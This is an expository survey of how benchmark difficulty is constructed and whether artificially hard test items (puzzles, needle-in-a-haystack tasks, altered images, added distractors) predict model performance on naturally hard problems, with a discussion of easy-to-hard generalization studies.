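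Dellibarda Varela and colleagues compare this to satisfiability, where the hard random formulas also lie close to the boundary between solvable and unsolvable. The comparison rests on only two or three puzzle sizes, and part of their explanation is wrong. They say that puzzles with more than five pairs and a boat for three have more solutions, but by their own formula these have none. Even without the explanation, the basic result holds that a River Crossing generator that adds pairs, and enlarges the boat when needed to keep the puzzle solvable, will produce larger puzzles that are easier.

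### Nine puzzles and newer models

These collapse points are for models from early 2025. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, April 2026) tested six models, some of them much newer, on nine kinds of puzzle, each with at least five levels of difficulty. The puzzles were Tower of Hanoi, Checker Jumping, River Crossing, satisfiability, graph colouring, Sudoku, Rubik's Cube, measuring water with two jugs, and sums in which letters stand for digits. GPT-5 Pro passed about 80% of the tests overall and Gemini 3 Pro more than 70%, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the only model also tested in Apple's study, broke down at much lower levels of difficulty. OpenAI and Google have since released stronger models, so even these figures are a poor guide to where the limits are now.

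The ranking of the models changed from puzzle to puzzle, which is more interesting than the totals. GPT-5 Pro did best on satisfiability, passing all six levels, but failed the fourth level of Tower of Hanoi, which Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 passed. DeepSeek V3.2 was the only model to solve the sixth level of Rubik's Cube, but it broke down early on several other puzzles. On Sudoku, almost every model failed at every level. Some of this may be noise or the result of strict marking, since an answer in the wrong format counted as a failure. But if the puzzles rank the models differently, they can't all match the ranking that real research problems would produce. Anyone who wants to use a constructed puzzle as a stand-in for frontier problems would first have to justify the choice of puzzle.

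Utsho and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from the sudden drops in accuracy. They hypothesize that a model that really follows an algorithm should get worse gradually, while one that relies on superficial patterns should collapse. But they also assume that small errors multiply over the steps, so on Tower of Hanoi a solver that follows the right algorithm and occasionally slips would collapse too. The shape of the accuracy curve therefore can't distinguish between the two kinds of solver. The position and kind of the first error are better evidence, and both studies recorded errors such as attempts to move a disc that was not on top of its peg.

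### The same puzzle with monsters

People can find Tower of Hanoi hard or easy for reasons unrelated to its size. Psychologists showed this by changing the puzzle's story while keeping its underlying structure. Three monsters of different sizes hold three crystal globes of different sizes, and each monster wants the globe that matches its own size. In a "move" version, the monsters pass the globes to one another, so the monsters act as the pegs and the globes as the discs. In a "change" version, each monster keeps its globe and makes it grow or shrink, so the monsters correspond to the discs and the three possible globe sizes to the pegs.

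The rules of monster etiquette match the rules about discs exactly. For example, when two monsters hold globes of the same size, only the larger monster may change its globe, just as only the top disc on a peg may move. Each version has 27 possible arrangements, and every legal move in one has a counterpart in the others. Psychologists call such puzzles isomorphs. A common form of the monster puzzle takes five moves, fewer than the ordinary three-disc tower.

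In Hayes and Simon's 1977 experiments, the change version took people about twice as long on average as the move version. Kotovsky, Hayes and Simon (1985), in *Why Are Some Problems Hard?*, compared a wider range of stories. The hardest took about 16 times as long as the easiest, which was the original with discs and pegs. All the versions had the same number of arrangements and the same solution length, so neither could explain the difference. Kotovsky, Hayes and Simon traced it mainly to how hard the rules were to apply. People can see which disc is on top of a peg, but in a change puzzle they have to remember which globes currently match, compare the sizes of the monsters holding them, and then check the size the globe would become. They typically made moves for a long time without getting closer to the goal, then finished quickly once they had practised the rules enough to plan two moves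 ahead.

The gap between the easy and hard versions was much smaller than a factor of 16 when later experimenters had people move the pieces on a computer screen. That fits the explanation, because people have less to remember when they can see the pieces. This kind of difficulty also differs from the missing idea in the matchstick problems, since someone can understand every rule of the change puzzle and still find the rules exhausting to use. A generator that sets difficulty by the number of discs would give every version of the puzzle the same score.

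## Long documents and added distractors

Adding discs to Tower of Hanoi makes it harder by adding steps to the solution. A long document can instead be hard because most of it may have nothing to do with the question. This difficulty is easy to build because a program can hide one fact in as much irrelevant text as a model can accept.

The simplest version is the needle-in-a-haystack test, which Gregory Kamradt published in 2023. The experimenter inserts one sentence (the needle) in a long run of unrelated essays (the haystack) and asks the model about it. For example, the sentence might be "The code for the north warehouse is 48213", and the experimenter would ask for that code. RULER, a widely used set of generated tests, has harder variants. In one, the text also contains codes for the south warehouse, the east warehouse and many others. In another, the north warehouse has several codes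 and the model has to list them all. RULER also includes tasks that require following a chain of references or combining information from the whole text.

Laban, Fabbri and colleagues (2024), in *Summary of a Haystack*, moved further from the original. They had a language model generate roughly 100 documents on one topic, such as students discussing an exam, and controlled which facts appeared in which documents. The model under test had to summarise what the documents said on a question, such as how the students dealt with stress, and cite every document that supported each point. Five documents mentioned taking a five-minute break after every 25 minutes of study. A sample answer included this point but cited only one of the five, along with one wrong document. People scored an estimated 56% on the combined measure of content and citations, while GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus scored below 20%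 when given all the documents.

### Needle tests and realistic tasks

By 2024, developers routinely reported needle scores as evidence that a model could handle long documents. *HELMET* (Yen, Gao and colleagues, 2024) examined whether those scores predicted performance on other tasks. It tested 59 models on seven categories of task, at five lengths from about 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. One category was artificial recall. The others were answering questions from retrieved passages, writing answers with citations, ranking passages by relevance, learning a classification from many examples, answering questions about books and scripts, and summarising novels or legal documents.

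These tasks are realistic in that people want such things done, but they are not frontier problems, and most are partly constructed. For the retrieved-passage questions, the researchers took a passage containing the answer and filled the remaining space with Wikipedia passages that a search program had judged relevant but that did not contain the answer.

Yen and colleagues then calculated rank correlations between the artificial and realistic tasks for 35 instruction-tuned models (models with extra training to follow requests) at the longest length. No artificial task had an average correlation above 0.8. Most models scored either close to 100% or close to zero on the plain needle test, so it could hardly distinguish models within either group. A few of the scores at 128,000 tokens show the problem:

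| Model | Plain needle | Retrieved-passage questions | Ranking passages | Answers with citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 70 | 50 | 44 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 36 | 71 | 60 | 44 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100 | 60 | 14 | 3 |
| Jamba 1.5 Mini | 100 | 57 | 15 | 3 |

Gemini 1.5 Pro usually missed the needle but ranked passages better than the three models that always found it.

The RULER variant with many similar needles separated the models' scores more and correlated better with the realistic tasks. The retrieved-passage questions, a hybrid of human-written questions and a haystack whose size a program could adjust, correlated best with the other realistic tasks. On one set, HotpotQA, which requires combining two passages, scores rose almost linearly with scores on questions about novels.

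### What a correlation of 0.8 is worth

Yen and colleagues call simple artificial tasks poor predictors of real performance, which seems too harsh for the better ones. If scores on two tests are roughly bell-shaped, a rank correlation of 0.8 means that the tests rank two randomly picked models in the same order about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Two of the realistic categories, learning from many examples and writing with citations, also correlated weakly with most of the others, so no single test could have predicted all of them well.

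But much of that 80% may come from easy comparisons. The pool included both small open models and the best commercial ones of the time, and almost any sensible test will put GPT-4o above a model with a few billion parameters. Image recognition researchers have corrected for general model quality, but the HELMET figures are not corrected for it. A developer choosing between two similar models, or two versions of the same model, would get less help than 0.8 suggests.

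Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026) found much higher correlations in a newer comparison, *A Decomposition Perspective to Long-context Reasoning for LLMs*. They tested 11 open models on generated tasks and three existing long-document benchmarks. The rank correlation with the benchmark average was 0.95 for their needle task and 0.94 for a version with misleading needles, but only 0.17 for Oolong-synth, another artificial test.

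Unlike the plain version, their needle task required the model to find a marker in the text and then solve the question that followed it, which could be a mathematics problem. Scores ranged from 5% to 74%, so the test separated the models, but it also measured general problem-solving. All 11 models were built on the Qwen family and had 7 to 32 billion parameters, which makes it more likely that different tests would rank them in the same order. The result still shows that an artificial task can rank models well if it leaves room for their scores to differ. Adding distractors did not improve the correlation, which is evidence against the idea that they are always what makes a needle test useful.

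Some artificial tests are too easy to distinguish between methods. *CoPE* (2026), a comparison of methods for extending models to longer inputs, found that every method was nearly perfect on two RULER needle tasks up to 64,000 tokens, though the methods differed substantially on realistic tasks. On another artificial task, finding numbers in a list, it reports accuracy of about 35% at every length from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens, so length had almost no effect on difficulty, even though it was supposed to set it.

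### Why similar distractors are harder

A model can find a code number in the middle of an essay by looking for the sentence that doesn't belong. When every paragraph contains a similar code, the model has to work out which one the question is about.

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *A Controllable Examination for Long-Context Language Models*, tested this by changing the text around the target facts while keeping the facts the same. Their documents are short biographies of invented people, and a question might ask for one person's hobby. They then put the same target biographies into unrelated essays. When a question required a single fact, accuracy was 7.9% lower with the target among other biographies than among essays. On harder versions that required finding more facts, the gap grew to 28.3% and then 88.9%. Packing more distractors into the same length also lowered accuracy. Across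 12 models, scores on the biography tests correlated at 0.853 with HELMET scores and only 0.559 with RULER scores, although the biographies are as artificial as RULER's tasks.

The same contrast appears in arithmetic problems only a few sentences long. In one school problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four, and sells the rest for $2 each. An irrelevant addition might be that five of the eggs are slightly smaller than the others. *GSM-SEM* (2026) describes a 2023 test called GSM-IC, which added irrelevant sentences to problems like this and caused large drops in accuracy. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) includes a version called GSM-NoOp, in which one tempting but irrelevant clause reduced GPT-4o's accuracy from 94.9% to 63.1%.

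Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, rebuilt that test with controls. They gave Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model, several versions of the same problems and let it reason step by step:

- With no addition, it solved 95.0%.
- With filler that contained no number, it solved 94.1%.
- With filler that contained a number but no reason to use it, it solved 89.8%.
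- With a clause that seemed to call for a calculation, it solved 78.0%.

A clause that did require one more calculation reduced the model's accuracy less, to 91.2%. By altering the model's internal activity, Qu and Gomes traced the failures to the stage where it selects which operations to perform. Doubling the output of 134 components at that stage corrected about half of the wrong answers, compared with 19% for a similar number of randomly chosen components elsewhere.

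Later models have mostly overcome these short distractors. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) added irrelevant context to the 100 problems from which GSM-Symbolic was made. GPT-4o mini's performance collapsed, but o4-mini's and Gemini 2.5 Flash's did not. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) found that Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini did not get worse on GSM-IC as they reasoned longer.

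Stronger models can still fail on long documents. In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench*, Jain and Velingker (2026) asked models to find five consecutive words in alphabetical order in a list of about 26,000 random strings of letters. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 97% of the time. When the researchers scattered eight near misses through the list, each with one pair of words out of order, it succeeded 1% of the time. When they put eight near misses of the same kind next to the target instead, it succeeded 98% of the time. The number of distractors is therefore a poor measure of difficulty.

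The effect was also much smaller with words from real documents. The scattered near misses lowered Opus 4.6 from 61% to 49% and left GPT-5.4 unchanged at 36%. The comparison is imperfect because the target sequences in real documents were longer and the near misses were made slightly differently. Still, someone who had seen only the random-string results would have expected a collapse on the real documents too. The failures may also have a simple cause. Most came from models reaching a limit of 16,000 output tokens, and with a limit of 128,000, GPT-5.4 improved from 62% to 92% on the random strings without near misses.

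Irrelevant text can hurt a model's performance even when it does not resemble the answer. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) placed extra text between the evidence and the question, and accuracy fell in five models even when they could reproduce the evidence exactly. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) found that models reason more briefly about a problem when it follows a long passage of Shakespeare. Padding can therefore test how well a model reasons in a long context, but a needle test does not measure this, because the model has nothing left to work out once it has found the code number.

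### Training on artificial documents

Training on artificial documents is a more direct test of transfer. Zhao, Yin and Durrett (2025), in *Understanding Synthetic Context Extension via Retrieval Heads*, took two models that could handle 8,000 tokens and trained them to handle 32,000. For each of three tasks, they compared real training data with several artificial versions. Some versions replaced names with meaningless four-character codes, some replaced the surrounding text with repeated filler, and one removed ordinary language altogether, leaving only lists or dictionaries of symbols. The scores below are for Llama 3 8B on the real tasks, where 1 is a perfect match with the correct answers:

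| Training data | Questions answered by one paragraph | Questions needing three facts | Citing the right documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| Symbols only | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.54 |
| Best artificial version | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.79 |
| Real data | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.81 |

Artificial data nearly matched real data on two tasks and barely helped on the third. No version of it was best for all three. On the one-paragraph questions, Llama 3 did worse after training on the version with real names and varied text, which looks the most realistic, than with no training.

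The uneven results may come from differences in the tasks' documents. The "real" documents in the citation task come from *Summary of a Haystack*, so a language model wrote them. In the three-fact task, the researchers reached 32,000 tokens by adding repeated sentences about green grass and blue sky. Artificial training fell furthest short on the one-paragraph task, the only one with a haystack of real passages that a search program had picked for their similarity to the question. Three tasks are too few to establish the pattern, but it fits the evidence on distractors.

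Zhao and colleagues also examined the models' attention heads, the components that select which earlier tokens to use when the model writes the next one. A retrieval head focuses on a piece of the text as the model copies it into the answer. On the three-fact task, training on real data produced 129 retrieval heads, realistic artificial data 112, and symbols 74. Roughly four in five of the heads from training on artificial data were also among the 129. Models tended to do better on the real task when their pattern of heads more closely resembled the one from training on real data.

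The model trained on symbols for the one-paragraph task shared many heads with the model trained on real data, but it had not learned to use them well on real text. When the researchers replaced the activity of the shared heads with activity from the model trained on real data, the symbol-trained model's score rose from 0.48 to 0.73. Doing the same with random heads raised it only to 0.50. This is a useful way to check whether two tasks make similar demands on a model, but it requires examples of the real task, and the heads for the two question-answering tasks differed considerably from those for citation.

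Xiao and colleagues had more success training a mixture of skills. They used reinforcement learning on about 4,000 generated items, which required models to ignore misleading markers, assemble a question from pieces in several documents, or calculate with several answers. A 32-billion-parameter model's average score on six benchmarks rose from 46.3% to 54.0%. Two of the six were artificial, but the model also gained between six and eight points on each of the three benchmarks used in the correlation study. The training inputs had at most 24,000 tokens, and the improvement held on documents of 64,000 to 128,000 tokens.

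The training mixture mattered a great deal. Training the same model on LongReason, a set made by adding text around shorter problems, left its average at 45.8%. When Xiao and colleagues removed from the mixture only the items that required combining information from several documents, the trained model did worse than the untrained one on two of the realistic benchmarks.

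## Altered photographs and naturally different photographs

The correlations reported for long documents partly reflect the models' general ability, but image-recognition researchers have found a way to remove this effect. Their main study dates from 2020 and its models are long out of date, but its method is still the most developed one for testing whether success on artificially hard items predicts success on naturally hard ones.

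In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), Taori, Dave and colleagues tested 204 models in 213 conditions. The models sort photographs into the 1,000 categories of the standard ImageNet collection, such as bald eagle and toilet paper. In the artificial conditions, a program altered ImageNet's test photographs, for example by adding noise, blur or simulated fog at five levels of strength. Some alterations were adversarial, meaning the program calculated tiny pixel changes that would make a model fail. In the natural conditions, the photographs were unaltered and came from other sources. ImageNetV2 was collected by repeating the procedure that produced the original test set, ObjectNet shows objects in a variety of scenes, and two other sets consist of video frames.

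The new photographs are harder for models but not necessarily for people, who do about equally well on ImageNet and ImageNetV2. Unlike solving a research problem, classifying these photographs doesn't require a long chain of steps or a new idea, so the results are only an analogy for frontier problems. But the same method of comparison can be used on any kind of task.

### Subtracting what ordinary accuracy predicts

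Taori and colleagues use two models to explain the problem. Model A gets 80% of ordinary photographs and 75% of the new ones right. Model B gets 90% of the ordinary ones and 76% of the new ones right. B scores higher on the new photographs, but its accuracy falls by 14 points, while A's falls by only 5, so it seems wrong to call B more robust.

The size of the drop can also mislead. *ControlledShifts* (2026), a study of programs that predict trajectories, points out that a weak predictor's performance may drop only slightly because it was already poor. A model that guesses at random, for example, has no drop.

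Effective robustness avoids both mistakes by comparing each model with what is normal for its ordinary accuracy:

1. Take a group of models trained in the standard way, with no special method for making them robust. Taori and colleagues had 78.
2. Plot each model's accuracy on the new photographs against its accuracy on ordinary ones, and fit a line. The line fits best after replacing each accuracy *x* with ln(*x*/(1 − *x*)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%.
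3. Use the line to predict a model's accuracy on the new photographs from its ordinary accuracy. This prediction is called β.
4. Subtract the prediction from the model's actual accuracy.

The effective robustness of a model *f* is ρ(*f*) = acc<sub>2</sub>(*f*) − β(acc<sub>1</sub>(*f*)), where acc<sub>1</sub> is ordinary accuracy, acc<sub>2</sub> is accuracy on the new photographs, and β gives the usual acc<sub>2</sub> of standard models with the same acc<sub>1</sub>. Suppose standard models with A's ordinary accuracy usually get 68% of the new photographs right, and those with B's get 81%. Then A's effective robustness is +7 points and B's is −5 points.

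A method can raise ρ while making the model less accurate on both sets, so a high ρ isn't enough to make the method useful. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, which is how much the method changes accuracy on the new photographs.

### Little transfer from altered pictures

On ImageNetV2, the line fitted the standard models almost perfectly, so general ability explained nearly all the differences between them on the new photographs. Methods designed to make models robust mostly left them on the same line, even when those methods greatly improved performance on altered photographs.

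A ResNet-50, a standard network of moderate size, got 42% of the corrupted pictures right on average. A version trained on heavily distorted pictures got 58% right and had almost the same accuracy as the plain version on ordinary photographs. But its effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was −0.1 points, compared with −0.8 for the plain version. Across all models that used a robustness method or extra training data, the correlation between effective robustness on corrupted pictures and on ImageNetV2 was only 0.24. For effective robustness on adversarially changed pictures, the correlation with ImageNetV2 was −0.05.

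"Little or no transfer" fairly summarizes the results for ImageNetV2 and for ObjectNet, where the correlation with corrupted pictures was −0.01. It is a less fair summary for single frames from the two video sets, where the correlations were 0.61 and 0.52.

A moderate correlation didn't mean that training on altered photographs would help with naturally different ones. Effective robustness to one version of the brightness test had a correlation of 0.56 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, but a model trained on pictures with altered brightness gained nothing on ImageNetV2. Another model, trained on pictures with altered colour saturation, lost 1 point when the saturation changed, while an ordinary model lost 12. On videos, it lost 18 points and the ordinary model lost 19. An earlier study had reported correlations near 0.95 between accuracy on videos and accuracy under changes of colour.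 Taori and colleagues found correlations between 0.1 and 0.5, and attribute the difference partly to their correction for ordinary accuracy and partly to cleaner video data.

They found two main exceptions. The first was training on larger and more varied collections of photographs, which produced small and inconsistent gains in several natural conditions. Models trained on a billion Instagram pictures gained about 1.5 points on ImageNetV2, while one trained on 300 million pictures collected by Google gained nothing. Training on random subsets of ImageNet lowered accuracy but left models on the line, which suggests that variety matters more than quantity. However, the experiment didn't test datasets larger than ImageNet, so it can't rule out that quantity helps at that scale.

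The other exception was adversarial training, in which a model is trained on pictures with small changes designed to fool it. These models were unusually consistent across neighbouring video frames, with an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one video set and 4.9 on the other. This makes sense, because neighbouring frames also differ by small changes. But the training reduced general accuracy so much that adversarially trained ResNet-50s got fewer frames right than the plain version, by an average of 8.5 points on the first set.

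### Photographs that one model failed

ImageNet-A also consists of unaltered photographs, but only ones that a ResNet-50 had classified wrongly. The usual straight line relating ImageNet accuracy to accuracy on another test set bends sharply here. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet score close to 0.5% on ImageNet-A, the same as guessing. Above that point, each additional percentage point on ImageNet comes with at least eight on ImageNet-A.

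The bend comes from how the photographs were selected. They were chosen because ResNet-50 got them wrong, so it is bound to do very badly on them, and weaker models probably make many of the same mistakes. Some of the photographs may be hard for any model, but others were selected only because of some peculiarity of ResNet-50, and a better or merely different model can get those right.

Taori and colleagues describe the same thing happening with Swag, a language test whose makers also filtered the questions against existing models. At publication, the best model scored 59% and a human expert scored 85%. Two months later, a new model called BERT scored 86%.

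Selecting items that models fail is therefore another way to construct difficulty, even if every item is natural. When research questions are chosen because today's models fail them, some of their difficulty will be specific to those models, though the set may look like a sample of naturally hard problems. A training method that only changes which mistakes a model makes could then appear to make progress on hard problems.

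### Blurred photographs, paintings and French shops

*The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) was the main reply. It argued that an earlier version of Taori and colleagues' study had been too pessimistic, and tested natural conditions closer to the artificial ones. Hendrycks and colleagues collected 1,000 naturally blurry photographs and 30,000 renditions of ImageNet objects, such as paintings, toys and embroideries. The table shows error rates for a plain ResNet-50 and for one trained with two methods of distorting pictures, neither of which uses the alterations in the test.

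| Test pictures | Plain ResNet-50, % wrong | Trained on distorted pictures, % wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 23.9 | 24.2 |
| Simulated blur | 65 | 45 |
| Real blur | 58.7 | 51.7 |
| Paintings, toys and other renditions | 63.9 | 53.2 |

The improvement on real blur can't come from better general ability, because accuracy on ordinary photographs did not improve. The ten models tested also ranked in almost the same order on simulated and real blur, with a rank correlation of about 0.94. But the gain on real blur was only about a third of the gain on simulated blur, so the simulation was much better at predicting which methods would help than how much they would help.

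Other natural changes gave a different result. Hendrycks and colleagues trained models to recognise types of business from photographs of shopfronts in the United States, Canada and Mexico, then tested them in France. The plain model's error rate rose from 27% to 57%, and training on distorted pictures either barely reduced the error rate in France or slightly increased it. They suggest that French architecture and shop design differ in ways that the distortions don't reproduce. Results were similar for photographs of clothing in which the viewpoint, zoom or amount of the garment hidden varied.

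The results of Hendrycks and colleagues on blur and renditions refute the idea that artificial tests are useless. But calling them a "resounding validation" of such tests, as the paper does, is too strong given the results on French shops and the paper's own conclusion that no method helps consistently. When Taori and colleagues added the new methods and renditions to their own study, the same kind of ResNet-50 had a large effective robustness of 10 points on the renditions, but still had none on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet.

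The pattern is fairly easy to explain. Models often rely on texture, which both the distortions and the renditions disturb, while recognizing a new country's shopfronts requires different knowledge. An artificial test seems informative when it disrupts the same thing as the natural change. This is encouraging for simulated blur, but it is hard to check whether a test meets that condition for a problem nobody understands yet.

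### Models trained on captions

The next large change came from training data. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced CLIP, a family of models that learn by matching pictures from the web with their captions. CLIP can sort photographs into ImageNet's categories from the category names alone, without training on ImageNet. Used this way, it closed up to 75% of the accuracy gap between ordinary and new photographs. Adapting it to ImageNet then raised its accuracy there by 9.2 points but slightly lowered its average accuracy on the natural shifts.

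*Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2024) compares CLIP with standard models of the same design. With a ResNet-50, the standard model got 76% of ordinary photographs right and 35% of the renditions, while CLIP got 60% of the photographs and 61% of the renditions. CLIP was less accurate than the standard models on artificial alterations and attacks. Its lower accuracy on ordinary photographs would predict much of that deficit, since its effective robustness to artificial changes was about the same as theirs. So CLIP had gained a great deal on natural changes and little or nothing on artificial ones, the reverse of many earlier methods. Wang and colleagues warn that part of the gain on natural changes may come from overlap between the test pictures and CLIP's training data.

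The size of the natural gain depends on which photographs count as ordinary. In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) trained caption models on two collections of web pictures, YFCC and LAION. With ImageNet as the ordinary test, the LAION models had an average effective robustness of 6.0 points. This fell to zero when Shi and colleagues added a second ordinary test, made from LAION, and fitted a plane instead of a line to predict accuracy on the new photographs from accuracy on both tests. When they used only the YFCC test as the ordinary one, models trained on ImageNet looked more robust than models trained on YFCC.

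The caption models still recognised paintings better than their ImageNet scores suggested, but those scores had underestimated their general ability because the models had learned from a different mixture of pictures. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) also rules out the size of the training set as the cause, since changing the size without changing the mixture leaves effective robustness the same. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) measures robustness relative to ImageNet and finds most CLIP models clearly more robust, but accepts that the advantage disappears relative to YFCC. Anyone comparing methods has to choose between these baselines, which are suited to different questions.

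### Alterations that are no longer new

Collections of web photographs have also weakened the artificial tests, because these photographs already contain plenty of noise, blur and compression that recent models may have seen in training. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) therefore designed six stranger alterations for *LAION-C*, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of smaller pictures or covering it with patches of others, and tested 58 vision models and 19 people on them. The best models matched or beat the best people, whereas people had been far ahead on altered pictures a few years earlier.

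One model learned to handle the new alterations quite easily. After training on the same six distortions, its accuracy rose from 45% to 81% on the mosaics and from 25% to 67% on the covered pictures, and hardly changed on ordinary photographs. Li and colleagues trained it only to show that the pictures were still recognisable, and they think it probably used cues that people don't.

Designers of artificial tests therefore have to choose between realistic alterations, which are likely to be in the training data already, and alterations strange enough to be new, which may have little to do with real photographs.

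*CNS-Bench* (2025) reports a more favourable result. Fine-tuning a ResNet-50 on an equal mix of generated pictures and ImageNet photographs improved its accuracy on a set of real, unusual photographs. The ranking of models also changed with the strength of an alteration, so an average over all strengths can hide which model is best at a particular strength.

### The same calculation for easy-to-hard methods

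A similar comparison could be made of methods that train models on easy problems in the hope that they will solve hard ones. It would need a set of easy problems, a set of artificially hard ones and a set of naturally hard ones. Researchers would first use models trained without these methods to learn how to predict a model's normal score on each hard set from its score on the easy set. They would then apply each method to the same base model and measure how far the resulting scores exceed the predictions.

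The numbers below are invented. All are percentages of problems solved, with the predicted score in brackets.

| Method | Easy | Artificially hard | Excess | Naturally hard | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 30 (30) | 0 | 20 (20) | 0 |
| P | 80 | 43 (42) | +1 | 30 (30) | 0 |
| Q | 71 | 61 (31) | +30 | 21 (21) | 0 |
| R | 72 | 45 (32) | +13 | 30 (22) | +8 |

Someone who tested only on artificially hard problems would choose Q, which is almost useless on natural ones. P and R do equally well on natural problems, but P improves performance on everything, as a larger model or more training might. Only R improves performance on hard natural problems by more than its score on easy problems predicts. P may still be worth using, but it isn't evidence of easy-to-hard generalization specifically.

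Three methods would be far too few to establish a pattern, but with several dozen, one could calculate the correlation between the two columns of excesses. A high correlation would make artificial problems a reasonable way to choose between methods, even if they exaggerated the gains. If the correlation were near zero, a large gain on longer chains or bigger instances would give little reason to expect a large gain on natural problems.

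The image results suggest some precautions. The easy set should cover what the models were trained on, or differences in training data will look like differences in generalization. The naturally hard problems should not be chosen because a particular model failed them. An artificial set made with the same generator as a method's training problems will give that method an advantage, much as training on the exact distortions did in *LAION-C*.

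The natural problems would also have to be solvable by at least some models, because a line can't be fitted if every model scores zero. That excludes the open problems that people most want the methods to solve.

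## What makes human-written problems hard for models

Exam and textbook questions vary in length and number of steps, as generated problems do. If models tend to fail the longer questions, that is some reason to trust generators that make problems harder by adding length. If they don't, length may matter little outside generated problems.

### Training on the easy questions

In a 2024 study, Hase and colleagues used four question sets: school science, high-school and college science and mathematics, yes-or-no trivia that requires combining several facts, and GSM8K, a set of school word problems. They split the sets into easy and hard questions by up to seven measures, such as school grade, expert rating, question length and the number of reasoning steps in a human solution. On GSM8K, easy questions had two or three steps and hard questions had six to eleven.

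They then measured a model's accuracy on hard questions after it had seen easy examples, hard examples or none, either in the prompt or in training. Their main result is a ratio:

(accuracy with easy examples − accuracy with none) ÷ (accuracy with hard examples − accuracy with none)

In a hypothetical case, if a model gets 50% of hard questions right with no examples, 60% with hard examples and 58% with easy ones, the easy examples provide 80% of the gain from hard examples. Hase and colleagues usually found that easy examples provided between 70% and 100% of this gain, mostly using Llama 2 70B, an open model that is now very old. The percentage showed signs of falling when the test questions were much harder than the examples.

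The ratio can be high even when the model improves little. If hard examples raise accuracy from 50% to 51%, easy examples that raise it to 50.8% recover 80% of the gap. Hase and colleagues suspect that the examples bring out knowledge the model already has, which is plausible, since ten examples in a prompt can hardly teach college physics. That would make easy examples useful when a model has knowledge it isn't using, but it is less encouraging for problems that require the model to invent a solution.

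Sun and colleagues trained models on solutions to competition problems of levels 1 to 3 and tested them on levels 4 and 5. Some models were generators, which write solutions, and others were evaluators, which score them. The evaluators generalized to the harder levels better than the generators did, which fits the common experience that checking a solution is easier than finding one. A developer can therefore have the generator write many solutions and the evaluator pick the best, or use the evaluator's scores as rewards in further training. However, the evaluator can only choose among the solutions the generator writes.

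Both studies mostly defined "hard" by some human standard. Hase and colleagues found that questions that were hard by one measure were often not hard by another, although average accuracy was lower on the harder questions whichever measure they used.

### Estimating difficulty from the models' own answers

In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) estimated difficulty from the results of thousands of models, without using human opinion. They treated the models as students and applied item response theory, a set of statistical methods that testing organisations use to work out the difficulty of exam questions and the ability of students from a table of right and wrong answers.

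The version they chose, the Rasch model, gives each language model a single number for ability, *a*, and each question a single number for difficulty, *d*. The probability of a correct answer depends only on the difference:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*a* − *d*)</sup>)

When ability equals difficulty, the probability is 50%. Some other values are:

| | Question with *d* = −1 | Question with *d* = 1 | Question with *d* = 3 |
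|---|---|---|---|
| Model with *a* = 0 | 73% | 27% | 5% |
| Model with *a* = 2 | 95% | 73% | 27% |

A program estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit the models' answers. If every model has answered every question, ranking the questions by estimated difficulty gives essentially the same order as counting how many models failed each one. The formula doesn't account for why a model failed, so a question with a confusing distractor and a question that needs an unusual idea can have the same *d*.

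The answers came from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public site that ran open models on standard tests. Kordi and colleagues used six of the tests, each with between 756 and 12,032 questions and results from at least 4,354 models. Many entries on the leaderboard were variants of the same few base models, so there were fewer independent results than models. But the difficulty estimates also worked for the newer Qwen3 models, which were not used to produce them. The accuracy of these models fell consistently from the easiest questions to the hardest.

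### Training on one tenth at a time

Kordi and colleagues next sorted each test's questions by difficulty into ten equal bins. They trained a model on one bin and measured how much its accuracy changed on the other nine. They repeated this for every bin and for seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

Training on one difficulty bin helped most on neighbouring bins, and the benefit faded with distance in both directions. Sometimes the trained model did worse than the untrained one. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge, a 14-billion-parameter model trained on the easiest tenth of questions improved on other easy questions but did badly on those of about middling difficulty and above. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of varied reasoning tasks, training the same model on the hardest questions made it worse at easy ones. On the school science questions, training on one bin didn't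 help much with any other. On GSM8K, gains carried over to other bins moderately well for the Qwen models and hardly at all for the Llama models.

Kordi and colleagues conclude that earlier work may have overestimated easy-to-hard generalization. Part of their explanation is that human measures of difficulty don't separate problems that are easy for models from those that are hard for them. If so, the "easy" and "hard" sets in the 2024 studies overlapped heavily in difficulty for models, and generalizing from one to the other was a smaller achievement than it seemed.

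The two sets of results measure different things, so they conflict less than they appear to. Hase and colleagues divide the gain from training on easy examples by the gain from training on hard ones, while Kordi and colleagues report the gain itself. If training on hard questions would have added only a point or two, training on easy ones could achieve most of that gain and still show up as nearly zero in Kordi and colleagues' newer study. Their results can't be used to check this directly, because they left out each model's results on the difficulty bin it was trained on, where the training and test questions would have been the same. The study therefore doesn't measure how much training on hard questions helps with other questions of equal difficulty.

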